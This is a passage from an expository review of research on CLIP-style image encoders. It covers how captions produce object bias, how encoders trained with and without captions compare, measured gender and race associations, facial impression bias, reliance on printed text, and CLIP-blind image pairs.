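When the variables are independent, the result matches the theorem almost exactly. The pattern was similar for photographs of real objects whose colour, shape, size, background and camera height varied independently. A factor was easy to predict from the image vectors if the captions described it reliably, and hard to predict otherwise.

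The right-hand column of the table matters more for web images, where most things are correlated. If captions name animals but never give their size, the vectors can indicate that an elephant is probably larger than a mouse, but in the ideal case they would contain nothing about whether a particular elephant is unusually small. A language model that receives these vectors could then give the animal's typical size even when the one in the photograph is a different size, which is one way an encoder could acquire defaults.

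Correlation also limits what editing captions can achieve. Cai and colleagues suggest that dataset builders could state their values openly and choose what captions mention accordingly, but warn that a sensitive attribute may remain predictable even if no caption names it. They call omissions and errors in captions "epistemic filters" because these determine which aspects of an image the vectors depend on.

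Omitting information from captions can also be useful. In the simulation, the researchers changed the distribution of two variables between training and testing. A classifier built on the vectors was more robust to this change when the captions had omitted or scrambled suitable variables, because the vectors no longer depended on them. Whether an omission is a defect therefore depends on the task. An encoder that doesn't encode camera angle may recognise products more reliably but be a poor choice for guiding a robot arm.

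### Information imbalance and object bias

Most details in web images fall between the theorem's two extremes, because captions mention them only some of the time. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) had already explained what training should do in this case. Its explanation starts from information imbalance, meaning that an image holds far more information than its caption.

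The imbalance affects the two encoders differently. The text encoder can represent everything in the caption, since most of it will also be in the image. The image encoder has to produce its vector without the caption. A photograph of a black cat on a sofa might be captioned "cat", "black cat asleep" or "our new sofa". If the cat, its colour and the sofa each take up a third of the vector, the vector matches all three captions moderately well. But if most captions of such photographs name the cat, the average match is better when the cat takes up most of the vector. Captions on the web usually name the main object, so training produces object bias, a tendency to represent objects more strongly than attributes or relations.

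Schrodi and colleagues argue that objects dominate because captions are more likely to name the objects in an image than their attributes. Overall word frequency doesn't explain the dominance, since they found more mentions of attributes than of objects in LAION-2B. The word "black" can apply to cats, shoes and cars, so it appears often even if most captions of black things leave it out.

To test this, they needed a measure of object bias that didn't depend on how hard a recognition task was. For each object $o$, let $\Delta_o$ be the average similarity between two images that both show it, minus the average similarity between an image that shows it and one that doesn't. Define $\Delta_a$ in the same way for each attribute $a$. With $O$ and $A$ as the sets of objects and attributes, their measure for images is

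$$\text{MOAD}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o\in O}\Delta_o-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\Delta_a\right).$$

A positive value means that sharing an object makes two images more similar than sharing an attribute does.

They then trained small CLIP models on images of handwritten digits that varied in stroke thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. Each caption was a string of words such as "yellow-swelling-9". The digit served as the object, and every caption named it. They varied how many of the five attributes the captions included, from one to all five, and kept the images the same. As the captions included more attributes, object bias fell and recognition improved.

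In a second experiment, the researchers trained five models, choosing a different factor for each and mentioning it in every one of that model's captions. Each model became biased towards its chosen factor. For example, the model whose captions always gave the colour represented colour most strongly. The bias in the first experiment therefore can't come only from digits being easier to see.

A third experiment separated how often each word appeared from how often captions mentioned each property. When every word appeared in a tenth of the captions, a caption always named the digit but gave its size only a fifth of the time. The models still favoured digits, with a MOAD of 0.34 to 0.41 depending on the length of the vectors. When every caption mentioned the digit and all its attributes, MOAD fell to between 0.14 and 0.22, even though many attribute words were far more common than any digit.

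Some of the bias remained, so incomplete captions don't explain all of it. One possible reason is that the digit rules out about nine tenths of the other captions in a batch, while size, which is either large or small, rules out only half. Even with complete captions, factors that rule out more of the other captions could take up more of the vector.

### Evidence from real captions

The digit experiments show that caption content can cause object bias, but their conditions were highly artificial. To test the explanation on real data, Schrodi and colleagues trained three CLIP models on captioned web images from CC12M. One model learned from full captions, one from a randomly chosen half of each caption, and one from a quarter. The full-caption model was clearly better than the half-caption model at matching images and text.

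It also had the smallest modality gap, the separation between image vectors and text vectors, which tend to occupy different regions of the shared space. Schrodi and colleagues attribute the gap to information imbalance too. If missing information prevents matching pairs from getting any closer, training can still lower the loss by pushing mismatched pairs further apart. The researchers trained another model on pairs of images instead of image-text pairs. With identical images, the gap was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.149 when they randomly cropped one image in the pair half the time.

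*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) disputes this explanation using a toy case in which two images share one caption. It concludes that the loss is lowest when all three vectors coincide, leaving no gap. But the paper's loss is just as low whenever the two images are equally far from the caption, however large that distance is, so the toy case doesn't rule out a gap.

The argument about the gap has little bearing on object bias, which Schrodi and colleagues didn't report for the CC12M models. Their evidence that incomplete captions cause object bias comes from the digit experiments. They also measured object bias in 98 existing contrastive models and found it in most, with less in models trained on larger datasets. However, models with less object bias weren't reliably better at recognising attributes, while models that were good at recognising objects tended to be good at attributes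 too. An attribute can still be readable when it takes up only a small part of the vector.

Cai and colleagues found that two OpenCLIP models trained on 400 million LAION pairs recognised animals and everyday objects better than emotions and character traits, which captions mention much less often. The theory predicts this, but the evidence is weak because it is also harder to tell from a photograph that someone is "thoughtful" than that an animal is a dog.

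### The same images with and without captions

Another way to find out what captions contribute is to compare CLIP with an encoder trained without them. A common choice is DINO, which learns by matching altered views of the same image. But the original CLIP learned from 400 million images and the original DINO from 1.28 million, so comparing them can't separate the effect of captions from the effect of more data.

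Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, removed this difference by training both kinds of encoder themselves, with the same architecture, the same 10 million images from DataComp and the same 20 passes through the data. They then tested how well a linear classifier could recognise things from each encoder's frozen features. The table shows the percentage correct.

| Test | CLIP | DINO |
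|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (general objects) | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| CUB (bird species) | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| Flowers (flower species) | 78.7 | 80.7 |

Captions made almost no difference to general object recognition but helped a great deal with car models and bird species. The researchers conclude that language helps with fine distinctions, although the flower results go slightly the other way. Captions may help most when they regularly name the exact category, as used-car advertisements probably do, but the researchers didn't check how often the captions did this.

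The researchers also looked for pairs of images that one encoder placed close together and the other far apart. Pairs that were close together only in CLIP tended to show the same kind of object, or the same written text, in different styles, while those close together only in DINO shared colours or a visual style. A follow-up test supports the finding about CLIP. Images of different letters and numbers had an average similarity of 0.713 in CLIP and 0.877 in DINO, so CLIP separated them better. For images of simple patterns such as grids and dots, the averages were 0.497 and 0.478, too close to show a clear difference between the encoders.

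Captions may not be the only cause of these differences. DINO's training also affects what an encoder represents, since it rewards features that stay the same when an image is altered. The comparison therefore shows the effect of replacing DINO's objective with caption matching, which isn't quite the same as the effect of adding captions alone. Details of the language training seemed to matter less. When the researchers replaced CLIP's loss with SigLIP's, or its text encoder with a frozen Vicuna, the average score of the resulting multimodal models fell by less than one point.

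The researchers built those multimodal models with the LLaVA-1.5 recipe and tested them on multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets. They repeated the comparison with Qwen2-7B as the language model instead of Vicuna-7B. The results are percentages of correct answers.

| Encoder and language model | General | Reasoning | Documents and charts | Reading text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with Vicuna | 46.2 | 41.2 | 33.2 | 47.5 | 41.4 |
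| DINO with Vicuna | 46.2 | 41.5 | 33.1 | 40.0 | 40.7 |
| CLIP with Qwen2 | 57.9 | 47.7 | 40.6 | 51.4 | 49.7 |
| DINO with Qwen2 | 54.0 | 47.6 | 39.9 | 47.6 | 47.7 |

With Vicuna, the only large difference is in reading text, where CLIP leads by 7.5 points. Pixio, the caption-free encoder in Yang and colleagues' comparison, was also weak at reading text, but in the present comparison different training images can't explain the gap. The smaller differences mean little, because the researchers chose each model's best checkpoint using the same questions they report results for. Ten million images is also very few by current standards, and the models could compare differently with billions.

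Changing the language model mattered as much for reading text as changing the encoder. DINO with Qwen2 scored 47.6%, about the same as CLIP with Vicuna. Qwen2 may be better at guessing among the answers offered. If not, the DINO encoder's vectors must contain information about written text that the model with Vicuna failed to use, even though DINO was trained without captions.

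## Stereotypes and defaults measured in the encoder

If captions with the word "nurse" mostly accompany pictures of women, signs that a person is a woman help an encoder match images with captions during contrastive training. Training can then move pictures of women closer to "nurse" even when they don't show nurses. Researchers have measured this association bias in well over a hundred encoders.

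### Two measures of association

Take a word $c$, a set $F$ of images of women and a set $M$ of images of men. The standardised difference is the gap between the two groups' average similarity to the word, divided by how much the similarity varies over all the images:

$$d(c)=\frac{\bar{s}_F(c)-\bar{s}_M(c)}{\sigma(c)}.$$

Here $\bar{s}_F(c)$ and $\bar{s}_M(c)$ are the word's average cosine similarities with the images of women and the images of men, and $\sigma(c)$ is the standard deviation of its similarities over both sets combined.

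Suppose "nurse" has an average similarity of 0.24 with the women's images and 0.22 with the men's, and the standard deviation is 0.02. Then $d$ is 1, meaning the word is more closely associated with the women's images. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare words and models, but it hides the absolute size of the gap. Averages of 0.221 and 0.220 would also give a $d$ of 1 if the standard deviation were 0.001.

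Embedding association tests use the same formula with two sets of words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. Each image's score is its average similarity to the pleasant words minus its average similarity to the unpleasant words.

The second measure, MaxSkew@k, starts from a search. The encoder ranks a pool of images by their similarity to a description that names no group, such as "a smart person", and the researcher looks at the top $k$. If $f_a$ is group $a$'s share of those images and $f'_a$ is its share of the whole pool, then

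$$\text{MaxSkew@}k=\max_a \log\frac{f_a}{f'_a}.$$

If the pool is half men and 70 of the top 100 images show men, the men's share is 1.4 times what it would be without bias, and the score is $\ln 1.4$, or about 0.34. A score of zero means every group has its expected share. The highest possible score rises with the number of groups, from $\ln 2$ (0.69) for two groups of equal size to $\ln 7$ (1.95) for seven, so a model's scores for gender and race aren't directly comparable.

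When the test compares images with words, both measures depend on the text encoder as well as the image encoder. They also use the image's summary vector, so they provide only indirect evidence about the patch tokens that a language model receives.

The measured bias also depends on the choice of labels, because CLIP assigns each image one of the labels it is given. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), an early audit, had CLIP classify 10,000 images from FairFace, a collection of face photographs balanced by race. The labels were 14 combinations of race and gender, three crime-related labels such as "thief", and four non-human categories. CLIP gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of male faces and 9.8% of female faces. Adding or removing a label can change these percentages without any change to the encoder.

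### The LAION-400M audit

Researchers need to know who appears in the training images to find out whether such associations come from the data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in a dataset of about 400 million image-text pairs used to train several OpenCLIP models. They had copies of 376 million of the images.

An object detector drew 277 million boxes around people. The researchers discarded boxes with a side under 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 200 million boxes in 108 million images. When one person checked 200 images, the boxes were correct in 82.5% of them, 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5% had a person without a box.

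For gender, three multimodal models labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers selected 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, and used most of them to fine-tune a SigLIP encoder that then labelled the full dataset. The encoder was right on 97.2% of the held-out boxes, but these were probably easier than average because all three models had agreed on most of them. On two other datasets with existing gender labels, its accuracy was 95% and 90%.

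The procedure for race and ethnicity was similar, with seven categories and an "unclear" label, but the alt text also had to contain a keyword linked to the category, such as a country. The classifier was 87.4% accurate on the test boxes. Two people then labelled 648 images by hand. Measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), their agreement with the classifier averaged 0.638 and their agreement with each other was 0.654. The classifier therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but people often disagree about race from a photograph. All the labels describe how someone looks to others, which may differ from how they identify.

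In the same check, the classifier never confused men with women, but it sometimes assigned a gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden. This could make the audit partly circular, because the classifier is itself a caption-trained encoder and may have the associations the audit is meant to trace.

About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. The classifier labelled people as white in about 28% of the boxes, four times as many as for Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes gave no clear indication of race.

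Girrbach and colleagues then searched the alt text for 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of the matching images with its baseline share of the dataset. Men's share was 57% higher than their baseline. The share of people labelled Middle Eastern was 206% higher, or about three times the baseline, and that of Black people was 51% higher. The increases were smaller for Southeast Asian (20%), Latino (19%) and South Asian people (13%), while the shares of white and East Asian people were each 22% lower. A caption containing "murder" might be about a detective, a victim or an actor, so these figures don't show that the captions call anyone a criminal. Contrastive training doesn't separate these roles well, because it matches the whole caption to the whole image.

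Sentiment followed a similar pattern. The researchers scored the captions with VADER, a tool that rates how positive or negative a text's words are, and excluded those with a neutral score. Of the remaining captions, 33% of those for images of men were negative, compared with 21% for images of women. Among racial and ethnic groups, Middle Eastern people had the highest share of negative captions, at 40%. Trained sentiment classifiers gave the same overall result.

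### From captions to encoder

The audit's main result compares the dataset with the models trained on it. For each of 2,261 words for social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", Girrbach and colleagues took the images that had the word in their captions and showed only women or only men. They measured bias in the data as the percentage of these images that showed women, and bias in the model as $d(c)$, defined above.

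A straight line fitted to these points explained 71% of the variation in model bias when the test images came from LAION-400M, and 57% and 64% with two other image sets. Curved fits explained only one to three percentage points more. The result was similar across 12 CLIP models, although the fit was worse for a second word list with more general adjectives. How often a word appears with pictures of women therefore predicts fairly well the direction of the encoder's bias for that word.

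The paper's figure of "60 to 70% of gender bias" refers to variation between words. The researchers didn't retrain a model on balanced captions, so the figure doesn't show that balancing them would remove 60 to 70% of the bias. The rest of the variation could come from indirect links (a word that often appears with "nurse" may pick up its gender association), amplification during training or measurement error. Some of the correlation may come from LAION's CLIP filter, which was more likely to keep pairs that fitted the earlier model's associations.

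The result for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't white to give reliable estimates. Captions for Black and Middle Eastern people in the dataset have higher rates of crime words, but this study doesn't show how much of that pattern the encoders absorbed.

### Why some encoders are more biased than others

If captions are the main cause, encoders trained on different data should differ in bias. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, tested this with 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They ran 26 embedding association tests on each model, using images, words or both. Some tests measured how closely the model associated social groups with pleasant and unpleasant things, and others did the same for flowers and insects or musical instruments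 and weapons.

About 79% of the 3,406 results went in the direction found in studies of people, but the exceptions include some of the tests most relevant to image encoders. When the tests compared pictures of people with pleasant and unpleasant words, images of Black people were on average closer to the pleasant words than images of white people were, which is the reverse of the human result. The result for age was also reversed, with older people closer to the pleasant words. Whether a test finds that CLIP "has racial bias" may therefore depend on whether it represents race with names or with faces.

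The researchers then ran a regression, in which the choice of dataset predicted a model's scores, while architecture, number of parameters and dataset size had no significant effect. Models trained on DFN data scored 0.608 higher on the scale of $d$ than models trained on CC12M, whose makers replaced people's names with a generic word for a person. Models trained on the other large web datasets scored 0.31 to 0.40 higher than the CC12M models. DFN data is selected by a data filtering network, a neural network trained to pick out high-quality image-caption pairs. The researchers conclude that filtering for performance makes social bias worse.

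The regression doesn't fully support this conclusion. Eight of the 26 tests measure harmless associations involving flowers and insects or instruments and weapons, but the regression estimates one effect per dataset across all the tests. Better models had stronger harmless associations, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.82 between association strength and performance on standard tasks. A dataset that produces good models will therefore get a higher "bias" coefficient even if it has no effect on social bias. The regression shows that data matters more than architecture for what these tests measure, but it is weaker evidence that DFN's filter makes stereotypes worse.

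*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compared individual models more directly. OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP share a training objective but learned from different data. The researchers measured how often each model matched pictures of people to crime-related labels. Their "Max Skew" score, which differs from MaxSkew@k, is the relative gap between two groups' rates. If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminal, the score is 0.5. For race, they averaged the score over all pairs of groups. The table shows the results on FairFace and on PATA, a set of pictures of people in scenes such as offices and sports grounds.

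| Model | Training pairs | Gender, FairFace | Gender, PATA | Race, FairFace | Race, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 3.59 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million | 0.23 | 0.20 | 5.28 | 1.54 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 0.45 | 1.86 | 1.64 | 0.69 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 2 billion | 1.07 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million | 2.18 | 3.10 | 2.76 | 2.18 |
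| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 2 billion | 2.65 | 1.24 | 4.02 | 4.64 |

The larger CLIP model (ViT-L/14) has a much smaller gender gap than the smaller one, but among OpenCLIP models trained on 400 million pairs, the larger one has the bigger gap. Moving from 400 million to 2 billion LAION pairs increased the gap in six of eight comparisons. Switching from OpenAI's data to LAION's had no consistent effect. It greatly increased the gender gap for the larger model and reduced it for the smaller one on FairFace.

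Some of this inconsistency probably comes from the score. The models gave crime-related labels to only 3% to 13% of images, and at such low rates a small absolute difference becomes a large relative one. If a model labels 1% of one group and 4% of another, the score is 3. The table shows that larger models and datasets aren't consistently fairer, but it doesn't establish that the source of the data matters most.

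In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025), the same team tested four multilingual models, including SigLIP 2, in ten languages and reported that each had a stronger gender skew than its English-only baseline. SigLIP 2 reduced the skew on words for social warmth and for power, but it kept the English associations with crime and strengthened them in Xhosa, a language with few captions online. It also carried English gender stereotypes into languages without grammatical gender.

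The comparison with English-only CLIP depends on which CLIP model is the baseline. In English on FairFace, the multilingual M-CLIP had a gender gap of 0.87 on the crime labels, well above the larger CLIP's 0.23 but below the smaller CLIP's 1.19. The study is more useful for showing where a measured bias can come from. As Al Sahili and colleagues explain, M-CLIP and another multilingual model, NLLB-CLIP, keep CLIP's image encoder and replace only its text encoder. Their image vectors stay the same whatever the language of the prompt, so any change in scores between languages has to come from the text side. A multimodal model that uses only the image encoder wouldn't inherit those differences.

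### Spurious correlations

A related problem arises when a model relies on a feature that often accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it, such as the grass around a cow. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models for reliance on such spurious correlations. Unlike tests of association, these tests have correct answers, so they measure mistakes rather than whether a model links a group with crime or unpleasantness.

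In one test, the model must decide whether a celebrity's hair is blond. Gender is the misleading clue, because few of the blond people are men. In the other, the model must decide whether a car in a composite picture is a city type, such as a compact, or a country type, such as a pickup. The background and a second object can both mislead it, as when a pickup stands in a city street beside a traffic light. The researchers report each model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

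Across the 194 models, parameter count had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, 0.48 with worst-group accuracy on hair and 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on cars. Training dataset size had correlations of 0.59, 0.57 and 0.41 with the same three measures. In 26 comparisons where only model size changed, the larger model's worst-group accuracy on cars was 4.2 points lower on average, but individual results varied widely. Three SigLIP 2 models of increasing size, trained on the same data at the same resolution, scored 82.4%, 34.4% and 50.4%.

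Sarridis and colleagues also attribute a 25-point gain on the car test to careful data selection. They compare models trained on DFNDR-2B (78.7%) with those trained on a collection of similar size that they describe as unfiltered (54.1%). But DFNDR-2B adds further processing, called dataset reinforcement, to DFN's filtering. Models trained on DFN-2B, which has only the filtering, averaged 62.8%, about the same as those trained on the loosely filtered LAION-2B (62.2%). Training on the larger DFN-5B gave good results on both tests, with 77.0% on cars and 86.2% on hair. DFN data also had the highest coefficient in Ghate and colleagues' regression, so a dataset can help a model ignore a misleading background without weakening its associations with groups of people.

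### Who counts as simply "a person"

An encoder can be biased in what it treats as normal. Linguists call a form marked if it adds something to the ordinary form, as "lioness" adds a suffix to "lion". People also tend to mark what they find unusual, so a writer may mention that one doctor is Black but not that another is white. This reporting bias could teach an encoder that "person" without an adjective means a white person.

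Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, tested one CLIP model, ViT-B/32, on FairFace's 86,744 training images. They checked whether each face matched "a photo of a person" more closely than any caption that added a race or ethnicity, such as "a photo of a Black person". The plain caption was the closest match for 47.9% of white faces but for no more than 5% of Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Latino faces. When the alternatives named a gender, it was the closest match for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. When they named an age range, the figures were about 58% for people in their thirties, 6.7% for those over 70 and under 1% for children below 10.

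*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) repeated the race test on three sets of faces, comparing the plain label with the label for the person's own group. CLIP scored the plain label higher for 51%, 54% and 33% of white faces. The percentages for the other groups were significantly lower in two of the sets.

Another possible explanation is that "a photo of a white person" may have a text vector that fits white people's faces badly, because "white" is also a colour. Those faces would then match the plain label better even if "person" is no closer to white faces than to others. Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) provide evidence against the idea that this fully explains the result. They blended faces of Black and white people in steps of 5% and measured each image's similarity to fixed labels. Similarity to "person" tended to rise and fall with similarity to "white",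 with a correlation of up to 0.82. Because the labels stayed the same, these changes come from the faces.

Wolfe and Caliskan also compared the image vectors with one another, which doesn't involve the text encoder. The average similarity between two images from the same group was 0.573 for white people and 0.626 for Indian people, and 0.566 for men and 0.592 for women. The researchers take higher similarity as a sign that the encoder gives more weight to what the group has in common. It could also reflect less varied photographs, or real resemblance among the youngest children, who had the highest similarity of any age group (0.692).

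*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) summarizes work by Wolfe and Caliskan, who found that models like CLIP associate being American with being white. They also found that an image generator guided by CLIP could lighten the skin in pictures of Black people when the prompt mentioned national identity.

### Judgements about faces

People form impressions of strangers from their faces, even of traits that a face can't show, such as honesty. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, asked whether CLIP models learn the same impressions. They used 1,004 computer-generated faces, each rated on 34 attributes by at least 30 online workers per attribute. For each face, they subtracted its similarity to one description ("someone who is untrustworthy") from its similarity to the opposite one. They calculated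 the rank correlation between these differences and the human ratings. The table shows averages for OpenCLIP models trained on LAION datasets of three sizes.

| Attribute | 80 million pairs | 400 million | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Attractive | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Electable | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Privileged | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
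| Trustworthy | -0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Wolfe and colleagues conclude that human-like impressions of traits a face can't show appear only in models trained on the largest dataset. That is true of trustworthiness, but models trained on 400 million image-caption pairs matched people's impressions of who looks smart or electable as well as those trained on the largest dataset. The models' trustworthiness scores rose and fell with their happiness scores, so the largest models may partly be detecting smiles.

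The best predictor of whether a model learned an impression was how much people agreed on it, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.76 in the three model families tested. This makes sense if captions are the source, since only a widely shared judgement would leave a consistent trace in them. But some of the correlation would appear whatever the source, because when people disagree, their average rating is noisier and so correlates less well with any model's output.

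Training on larger datasets made these models more human-like, but in Ghate and colleagues' regression, dataset size had no significant effect on bias. The two studies measure different things, since an encoder can rank faces for trustworthiness much as people do without placing one racial group further from pleasant words than another.

Since so many captions come from shops, an encoder might also learn to associate some people or places with wealth, expensive brands or luxury. None of these studies tests that directly. The closest test of an encoder is the "privileged" row in the table, where the correlation is weak. Girrbach and colleagues found luxury cars among the topics most strongly linked with Latino men, and Lamborghini among those linked with Latina women. But they drew these topics from descriptions that another model wrote for the images in LAION-400M, so the finding isn't evidence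 of what an encoder learned from the original captions.

### Different images, different rankings

In the first experiment of *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025), the choice of the least biased encoder depended heavily on the test images. The researchers compared 29 OpenCLIP models on PHASE, a set of 4,614 captioned photographs of people. They measured how often each model ranked an image's correct caption among its top five. Their measure of bias was the gap in that rate between men and women, or between people with lighter and darker skin.

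They then sorted the photographs into groups that all 29 models placed close together. Five groups had at least 100 images each, and their contents were easy to recognise: watermarked pictures, sports, music, people walking, and guitars. The table shows the rank correlation between the models' bias on each group and on the whole set. A value of 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both.

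| Image group | Gender | Skin tone |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Music | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Walking | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Sports | -0.01 | -0.08 |
| Guitars | -0.12 | not available |

Only the correlations for watermarked pictures were statistically significant. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias on the whole set had the highest on pictures of guitars. Groups can be as small as about 100 images, so chance alone would reorder the models somewhat, and the true rankings may be more stable than they appear in the table. But a developer who tests an encoder on a few hundred images faces the same noise, and would need many more pictures of the kind the system will process to tell which encoder is less biased.

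## What the encoder notices and what it misses

An encoder can miss something plainly visible in a photograph. Sometimes a more prominent feature, such as a printed word, dominates the image's vector, or two different images get nearly the same vector. In other cases, captions name an object so rarely that the encoder never learns to match it with its name. The cause matters because a language model may still be able to use a detail that is only faint in the vector.

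### Printed text

Many web images are book covers, posters, adverts or slides, and their captions often repeat the words printed on them. An encoder can match such an image to its caption by reading those words, without recognising anything else in the picture. For *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran text-recognition software on nearly 2 billion LAION-2B images and found printed text in 55% of them. In a third of all pairs, the caption shared at least one word with the text in the image. About 15% of all caption words appeared exactly in the image, or about 30% counting near matches, which allow for letters the software misread.

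LAION's CLIP filter probably made captions that repeat an image's printed text more common. Erasing that text and filling the gap from its surroundings lowered the average CLIP similarity between image and caption from 0.336 to 0.297, while erasing areas of similar shape elsewhere lowered it only to 0.326. LAION's threshold was 0.28, so some pairs probably got in only because of their printed text. In CC12M, which wasn't filtered with CLIP, 37% of images contained text and only 6% of caption words matched it exactly.

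To find out what these captions teach, Lin and colleagues trained small CLIP models on different sets of 3 million image-caption pairs. They did the same with BLIP, a model that can also answer questions about images. Unlike most questions in VQAv2, those in TextVQA require reading text in the image. The table shows the percentages correct.

| Training pairs | CLIP, ImageNet | BLIP, TextVQA | BLIP, VQAv2 |
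|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 20.4 | 15.4 | 71.1 |
| No text in the image | 22.8 | 13.7 | 71.2 |
| Text in the image | 7.1 | 19.1 | 68.9 |
| Text in the image, none of it in the caption | 19.3 | 14.0 | 71.1 |
| Every caption word printed in the image | 1.2 | 18.5 | 66.2 |

Text printed in the images did little harm as long as the captions didn't repeat it. When the captions contained only that text, the model learned almost nothing about objects. Those captions also tend to be shorter, which may be part of the reason.

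The same captions made BLIP better at reading, which may partly explain why caption-trained encoders beat Pixio and DINO on reading text in the comparisons described earlier. A developer who removes such captions therefore loses some of this reading ability. Lin and colleagues trained a CLIP model on 107 million LAION pairs whose images had no detected text. The average similarity between a printed word and the same word as a caption was 0.163 for their model, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. Its ImageNet accuracy was also lower, at 52.6% compared with 63.3%, but it had learned from about a quarter as many pairs.

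An encoder that relies on printed words has fewer cues where people make things themselves or buy them unpackaged. This study did not test whether that puts poorer households at a disadvantage, but it could contribute to the performance gap between income groups that other researchers have measured.

### Large objects and first words

Large objects also tend to dominate an image's vector. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) generated scenes containing one large object and three small ones, drawn from 72 kinds of everyday object. They compared each scene's vector with the vectors of images showing a single object. When the closest match was one of the four objects in the scene, it was the large one 65% of the time for OpenAI's CLIP, 78% for SigLIP and 85% for a CLIP model trained on LAION. With no preference for size, each figure would be 25%. The effect was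 much weaker in real photographs from COCO, where the figures were 43%, 37% and 39%. SigLIP is newer than OpenAI's CLIP, but its bias toward large objects was smaller only in the photographs.

Abbasi and colleagues attribute the encoder's preference for large objects to its architecture. They found that a large object covers more patches and receives more of the summary token's attention. They report the same preference in other vision transformers, which supports their explanation. Captions could still add to the preference, since in a sample of 200,000 LAION pairs they usually named the largest object early.

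The text encoder is biased towards whichever object the caption mentions first. When a caption listed four objects, the first was the closest match 50% of the time for OpenAI's CLIP and 71% for a model trained on DataComp. Two models trained only on text were slightly biased towards the last object, so the bias towards the first probably comes from training with images. This bias can change test results, but it doesn't affect the image vectors that a multimodal model receives. Abbasi and colleagues tested whether models could choose between a correct caption and one naming an object that wasn't in the scene. OpenAI's CLIP was right 99.6% of the time when the false object came first and the correct caption began with the largest object. When the false object and the largest object each came last in their captions, it was right only 52.2% of the time.

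The image vector still carries information about the smaller objects. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained linear classifiers on CLIP's vectors to identify the attributes of particular objects in computer-generated scenes. Accuracy was about 90% with two objects and fell to around 60% with many, still well above chance.

### CLIP-blind pairs

Other failures show up only when one compares two images. For *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), researchers searched ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of LAION images, for pictures that CLIP barely distinguishes although they look clearly different. They used DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, to judge the visual difference. If $c(x)$ is CLIP's vector for an image $x$ and $d(x)$ is DINOv2's, they kept a pair of images $x$ and $x'$ when

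$$\cos\bigl(c(x),c(x')\bigr)>0.95\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\bigl(d(x),d(x')\bigr)<0.6.$$

These are CLIP-blind pairs. A similarity of 0.95 is very high, since two faces from the same group averaged about 0.6 in Wolfe and Caliskan's measurements with another CLIP model. But a later network might still distinguish the images, because two vectors of length one with a similarity of 0.95 are 0.32 apart, compared with 0.89 at a similarity of 0.6.

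The search also misses pairs of images that both encoders confuse, and the researchers didn't look for pairs that DINOv2 confuses and CLIP separates. The method finds weaknesses in CLIP, but it can't show that CLIP is the worse encoder overall.

The researchers built a test called MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns) from these pairs. For each pair, they found a detail that CLIP seemed to have missed and wrote a simple question about it, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" The test has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model scores a point only if it answers correctly for both images in a pair, so random guessing earns 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, which means they got at least 91% of the pairs right.

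Of the models of late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than guessing. LLaVA-1.5 and most of the others scored below 25%, and even GPT-4V scored more than 50 percentage points below people.

The researchers also tested contrastive models directly. They sorted the questions into nine types, rewrote them as captions and assembled 15 pairs of images for each type. A model had to match both images in a pair to the right captions. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 19.3%, SigLIP 37.8% and a large model trained on DFN data 39.3%. A larger model with 5 billion parameters scored 33.3%, and higher image resolution didn't help SigLIP or the DFN model. The newer models did much better on colour and on the state of an object, but none scored more than 27% on orientation.

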